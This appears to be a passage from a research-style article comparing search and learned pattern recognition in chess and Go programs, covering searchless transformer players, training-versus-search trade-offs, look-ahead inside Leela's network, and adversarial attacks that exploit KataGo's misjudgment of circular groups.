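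KataGo itself followed with a version released on 29 July 2026. According to its training site, this was the first official version to support transformers, which were stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. In August the project began switching its self-play to them. By mid-September its developers suspected that training problems were still holding the new networks back. The analysis service AI Sensei adopted the strongest new network, with the same number of playouts and roughly the same speed as before, and reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights.

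The poor result for pure transformers on the small board evidently does not apply to every transformer, which isn't surprising because it came from six-block networks trained on a modest budget. But KataGo's ratings come from games with hundreds of playouts per move, so they don't measure how well the new networks play at a single visit. A better network is usually stronger both with and without search, but it would take a separate match to measure how much of the gain remains without search.

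### Chess without search

Chess offers more direct comparisons. A tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each played in three ways: by choosing the move the policy network rated highest, by choosing the legal move that led to the position the value network rated highest, and by searching with 400 visits.

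| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, one ply ahead | Search, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The program in the middle column looks one ply ahead, so it isn't quite searchless by the stricter definition used here, although Ruoss and colleagues count it as such. That single ply provided between a fifth and a third of the gain from the full search.

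Search added 566 rating points to Leela and 693 to AlphaZero in chess, compared with about 1,760 to KataGo in Go with a similar number of playouts. Draws are common in chess and compress the ratings, so the difference doesn't prove that Go networks depend more on search. It still makes chess a doubtful guide to how well a Go program could play without search.

Ruoss and colleagues also built their own player. They took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction. Only 1.3 percent of the positions in their test puzzles had appeared in training,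 so the network can't have memorised most of the answers.

Playing blitz against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster territory. Against other programs on the same site, it reached 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference:

- **The two groups seldom play each other.** A rating only compares players within a pool, and few games connect the human pool to the engine pool, so 2,299 in one may not mean the same as 2,299 in the other.
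- **People resign.** The network sorts its predictions into 128 levels, and a mate in three and a mate in five both land in the top one. With no memory of its previous move, it can wander between winning plans until it draws or even loses. A person who has already resigned never sees this, whereas an engine plays on.
- **Engines punish mistakes.** A chess master who looked through the games found occasional tactical errors, which an engine is more likely to exploit.

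They did not test which of these matters most, which would require playing a searching engine in both pools. If its rating also differed by 600 points, the pools would explain nearly all of the difference. Ratings for another network, Leela, hint in that direction. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Lichess bot that uses only Leela's policy network and has passed 2,600, while a different Leela policy network reached 2,224 against engines in Ruoss and colleagues' tests.

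The player also had help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's top five moves when both programs gave all five more than a 99 percent chance of winning. All the games against people were blitz, which leaves a human little time to calculate. The results against engines are more useful for judging whether patterns can replace search, because those opponents search too. In the tournament, the network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it should score about 9 percent against that version.

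### Can more training close the gap?

A network that imitates a search may learn habits that suit a program with a search to correct its mistakes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to remove such habits from BT4, a strong Leela network, by training it further on games it played against itself without search. The training rewarded moves that improved the estimated result. It also penalised the network for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising, so that its play would not narrow to a single line.

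After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 17 Elo points (plus or minus about eight) over a base rating of 2,374. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues point out that this was the best of many versions they tried, so the result probably overstates its strength. Another version raised accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent. These gains are small compared with the several hundred Elo points that a search adds.

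Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy much further, to 96.8 percent, but lowered the network's playing rating by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for game results as a measure of playing strength, as the prediction scores of early Go programs were.

In 71 percent of the puzzle positions that the original network got wrong, the winning move was its second choice, so a search that kept just two candidates would have included it. But the extra training corrected none of the errors where the original network had given the winning move a probability below about 5 percent.

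### Paying in training or paying in search

Most of these programs still depend on search, but they use it in training instead of during play. Labelling Ruoss and colleagues' training positions took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from 29 million games in which a search chose every move. The question is then how much training computation it takes to save a given amount during play.

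In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs with different amounts of computation and found that a program with ten times as much training needed only about a tenth of the computation during play to reach the same strength. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses part of his data, the search during training always covered 64 positions, and only the search during play varied. Differences in search during training therefore can't explain the gains from searching more in play.

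Suppose a program needs 640 visits per move to reach some level. With ten times the training it would need about 64, and with a hundred times the training, about six. Whether the extra training reduces total computation depends on how much the program will play. If training takes *T* units of computation and all the program's searching will take *S*, the original total is *T* + *S*. Ten times the training makes it 10*T* + *S*/10, which is lower only when *S* is more than ten times *T*. A program that analyses games for thousands of people might do that much searching, but one built for a single match would not.

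The pattern seems broadly similar in Go. Wang and colleagues found that extra visits added about as many Elo points to KataGo's weak networks as to its strong ones, so a better network could reach a given level with a smaller search. Between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, each doubling added about 150 points.

Eliminating search entirely would take far more training. AlphaGo Zero's earlier, smaller network ran 1,600 visits in 0.4 seconds, so five seconds of search with the larger one probably meant around 10,000 visits. At the rate Jones found for Hex, matching that strength in a single visit would take about 10,000 times the training. The original run lasted 40 days, so this would take over a thousand years on the same hardware. Nobody knows whether that rate holds for Go, or all the way down to one visit, and better network designs would shorten the time. Still, the estimate suggests why programs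 use search when they can.

### Is a single pass only recognition?

A network can look ahead even when the program using it doesn't search. The BT4 network has 15 successive layers, and the later layers could have learned to compute the consequences of moves that the earlier layers selected.

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this in Leela. One method was a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. They found evidence that the network represents good moves later in the sequence as well as the move it is about to play. They also identified particular attention heads, the parts that carry information between squares, that support this look-ahead.

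In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the computation through all of BT4. They approximated each layer with thousands of simple detectors, only 30 of which are active on a square at once. Many have a clear meaning, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". The researchers could then switch a detector off, or copy its activity to another square, and see how the move probabilities changed.

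In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there and no black piece can recapture. The network gave this move 28.8 percent. When Lin and colleagues made the network treat h7 as if a black rook defended it, the figure dropped to 9.3 percent. So the network was correctly using information about whether Black could recapture.

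Yet the network gave another move a probability of 35.8 percent and would have missed the mate. When the researchers removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the right move rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the error to detectors that gave too much weight to White's need to defend. A search that examined every legal move could not miss the mate, because it takes only one ply.

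The network therefore isn't a small copy of a tree search. It also seems to evaluate its candidate moves in parallel. Lin and colleagues found that the sets of 100 most influential detectors for the two most probable moves overlapped by only 7 percent on average.

Longer checkmates test how far such look-ahead might reach. Both Lin's and Miłosz's teams gave BT4 thousands of them to solve without search.

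| Moves to checkmate | Solved, Lin and colleagues | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75% |

The teams used different five-move puzzles, which may explain why those results are so far apart. In Miłosz and colleagues' test, the network had to get every move right, so longer puzzles gave it more chances to fail. The last column corrects for this by roughly estimating the success rate on the first move alone. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so the estimate for a mate in five is 58.0 divided by 77.2. This rate also falls as the mates get deeper, from almost 100 percent to about 75, so the extra moves account for only part of the decline.

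This would happen if the network could look only a few moves ahead, but it would also happen if the network relied on recognition. Long forced mates are rarer than short ones, so the network has probably had fewer examples to learn from, and their first moves may look less like the start of an attack. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare mates of the same length with familiar and unfamiliar patterns. If accuracy depended on familiarity and hardly at all on length, the case for look-ahead would be much weaker.

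The case that the network looks ahead would also be weaker if researchers could erase its representation of later moves without changing its choice of the first one. The later moves might then be a by-product, just as a person who recognises an opening can recite the continuation without working it out. Lin and colleagues' experiments with h7 show that information about Black's defences affects the choice. However, that information concerns a single reply, and the evidence comes from only one position in one network.

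Another test is to vary the number of layers, because a network that calculates step by step should need more layers to look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small transformer while keeping its total number of weights the same. Puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with two layers, 41 with four, 80 with eight, 81 with sixteen and 80 with thirty-two. The jump at eight layers fits step-by-step calculation, but the lack of any gain after sixteen doesn't. However, the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have offset the benefit of the extra steps.

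## Where do learned patterns fail, and does more search repair the failure?

Search usually makes a network play much better, but it relies on the same network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. It is good at correcting poor move suggestions. If the policy network gives a good move too low a prior, the search may take a long time to try it, but evaluations of the positions that follow will show what the move is worth. If those evaluations are also wrong, more search helps much less.

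Suppose each evaluation is off by about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. If the errors are independent, averaging over *n* positions reduces the error to about 0.3/√*n*, which is 0.003 for 10,000 positions. If the network overrates every position by 0.3 for the same reason, the average stays 0.3 too high no matter how many positions the search evaluates.

The search can overcome a shared error by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as those after a capture, but those evaluations have to outweigh the earlier ones. If the network rates a doomed position at +0.9 before the capture and −0.9 after it, the average turns negative only when more than half of the visits go past the capture. Whether that happens depends heavily on how many moves ahead the capture is.

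### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo seemed to be winning the fourth game of its 2016 match when Lee Sedol wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo had reportedly assigned this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the same as for its own move 37 two games earlier.

Unlike move 37, move 78 first arose deeper in AlphaGo's search tree, where positions get fewer visits. By the earlier estimate for PUCT, the search must visit a position about 40,000 times before it first tries a move with this prior there. Move 78 was also an opponent's reply, and overlooking such a reply makes the program overestimate its own plans.

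The low prior explains only part of AlphaGo's loss, because it stopped mattering once Lee had played the move. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called AlphaGo's reply, move 79, a mistake. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 percent then, and the estimate didn't drop sharply until move 87. AlphaGo then made several very bad moves and resigned after move 180.

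So AlphaGo failed to detect its trouble for eight moves, although the surprising move was already on the board. The value network may have misjudged the position, or Lee's best continuations may also have had low priors. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. According to beSUCCESS, David Silver told reporters that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". In June 2016 his colleague Aja Huang said the team had fixed this hole.

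### Ladders

A ladder is simple to read move by move but hard to judge at a glance. It works like this:

1. The attacker leaves a stone with one liberty, threatening to capture it.
2. The defender extends to that liberty, which is the only way to escape. The group now has two liberties.
3. The attacker fills one of them, leaving the group with one again. Usually only one of the two choices keeps the group trapped.
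4. The same situation recurs further along a diagonal, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. If the group reaches the edge of the board or a wall of enemy stones, it runs out of room and the attacker captures it. If it reaches a friendly stone first, it gains extra liberties and escapes, and the attacker is left with a trail of weak stones.

A ladder takes two moves by each side to advance one line across and one line up, so a ladder that crosses ten lines is 40 plies long.

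Reading a ladder requires following only one line, but MCTS also visits other moves along the way. If 90 percent of visits at each ply go to the move that continues the ladder, only 1.5 percent follow it for 40 plies, or about 24 visits out of 1,600. If the share is 70 percent, less than one visit in a million does. The search can read the ladder in few visits only if the network recognises the next move at nearly every step.

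Self-play networks such as AlphaGo Zero's recognise few ladders early in training. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, many Go programs misjudge whether a ladder will work, most often early in training and with small searches, but sometimes even with thousands of playouts per move.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, solved this by adding a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the answer to the network as an input. Coulom had done much the same for his move predictor in 2007. The routine is also a search, but it doesn't depend on the network's priors or evaluations, so it can correct them with little computation. Programmers can write such a routine only for a weakness they know about.

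### Large circular groups

Wang and colleagues looked for unknown weaknesses in KataGo by training an attacking program purely to beat a fixed copy of it. The attacking program learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, and it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies.

Their first attacking program won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass too early. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent when it passed, but under the rules of these games it got no credit for areas where the attacking program still had stones. A tiny search stopped this. The best version of the attack won 88 percent of games when KataGo had eight visits per move, 8 percent when it had 16, and none at 32 or more. KataGo's evaluation was badly wrong, but two passes end the game, so the search reached the real result almost immediately.

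Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacking program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. The new program found a weakness that remains even when KataGo runs very large searches, including in the ordinary version without the passing restriction.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacking program | Games played |
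|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already stronger than any human at a few hundred visits per move, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacking program is a poor Go player that ranked around 17 kyu on the KGS server and lost to a novice on the research team.

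KataGo loses these games when the attacking program captures a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human player could easily save the group in time. Such groups are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training games probably included few of them.

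The ring itself seems to cause the network's errors. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score or which groups would survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu suspects that information travels around the ring and the network counts the same liberties more than once, which makes the group look safer than it is. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

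Other leading programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, which even the best humans almost never beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others have used the weakness to beat Sai and FineArt. Shin Jin-seo's wins against KataGo in 2026 did not depend on it, as far as reports show.

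### How much does search help with these groups?

To test the effect of search more directly, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions when given 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

Search can therefore correct the mistake, but it may need hundreds of times as many visits. These games also came from an early version of the attacking program, trained against searches of at most 256 visits. The final version, trained against up to 131,072 visits, had learned to produce positions where the consequences lay further ahead. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, it captured the group an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's games.

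The researchers also examined five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move. Even with 1 billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. A shared error would likely produce this result, because most positions in the search still contain the ring and the network misjudges it in each. Low priors probably make the problem worse, since a network that rates a group as safe is unlikely to assign high priors to moves that save it.

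### Attempted repairs

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with circular groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original attacking program could no longer beat the newest networks when they used search. But after further training against those networks, the attacking program won 47 percent of its games against one of them using 4,096 visits per move.

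In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others by training new programs to attack each repaired network. The table shows how often some of these programs won.

| Network and repair | KataGo-style search of 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of training on circular groups | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further training with newer examples | 75% | 56% |
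| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |
| A new network built as a transformer | – | 78% |

The attacking programs differed from row to row, so the higher figures for May 2024 don't mean that the extra training made KataGo worse. The training did protect KataGo against the attacks it had seen. The program that had won 65 percent of games against the December network won only 3 percent against the May one. But a new program, trained with 9 percent as much computation as KataGo, found another way to exploit circular groups.

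Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an attacking program and a version of KataGo to resist it. Each version learned to beat the attacks from earlier rounds, but the final version still lost often to the next attack. A separately trained program won 81 percent of its games against the final version when that version searched 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096, so a moderate search can repair some forms of this weakness.

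The final version was also weaker than the KataGo network the researchers started from, winning only about a third of its games against that network when each used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited the number of attacks the network could learn from.

Another attacking program found a mistake unrelated to circular groups. KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, and the ban on repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but was much less successful when KataGo searched more. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

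### Would a transformer solve it?

All the programs with this weakness had used convolutional networks, which connect distant stones only through many layers and so might fail to follow a large ring. To test whether the architecture was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play.

They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits per move. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. The program beat Yilun Yang and split two games with Ryan Li. It lost to Li after falling behind in a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier programs, and won when he agreed to avoid that opening.

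The original attacking program, which had never trained against a transformer, beat this one in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge these groups. But a much deeper transformer might still avoid the problem, and their experiment did not test a network trained without self-play.

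Ju and colleagues' mixed network, ResTNet, has done better, reducing an attacking program's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. For a fair comparison with the results of Tseng and colleagues, researchers would need to train a new attacking program against ResTNet. KataGo's 2026 transformer networks need the same test, because greater strength in ordinary games does not show that a network evaluates circular groups correctly.

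### Endgames with known answers

In most positions nobody knows the best move for certain, so it is hard to tell how often a strong program makes mistakes. But in some endgames, safe stones divide the remaining open areas from one another, so a solver can analyse each area on its own and combine the results to find every winning move.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo. They began with 22 difficult problems in which White, playing first, can win by half a point, and also used modified versions from Müller's earlier research with more clearly separated areas. They then generated many easier positions, some by playing out the modified problems perfectly and the rest from simplified versions of one problem. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

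| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearly separated areas | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played endgames | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search removed more than a third of the network's errors on the original problems. It helped a much weaker network less, raising its success rate from 40 to 43.6 percent. Even with 102,400 visits, that network reached only about 60 percent. Positions in the two easier sets often had four to ten winning moves, so the high scores on those sets are weaker evidence of precision.

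KataGo also played out the endgames against the solver, with 500 visits per move. It kept its winning position in 90.8 percent of the games from the third set and in every game from the fourth. This is a good result, but KataGo made mistakes in some fairly simple endgames, and the solver exploited them. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had not learned the exact relative values of similar moves and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

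More search did not reliably correct this. On the difficult problems, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search grew towards 102,400 visits. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo never settled on that move, even with more than 200,000 visits. Search is supposed to be able to promote moves that start with a low prior, but here it promoted a losing one, and after 25,600 visits it concentrated almost entirely on that move.

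In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances of success, so the additional visits did not help it tell them apart.
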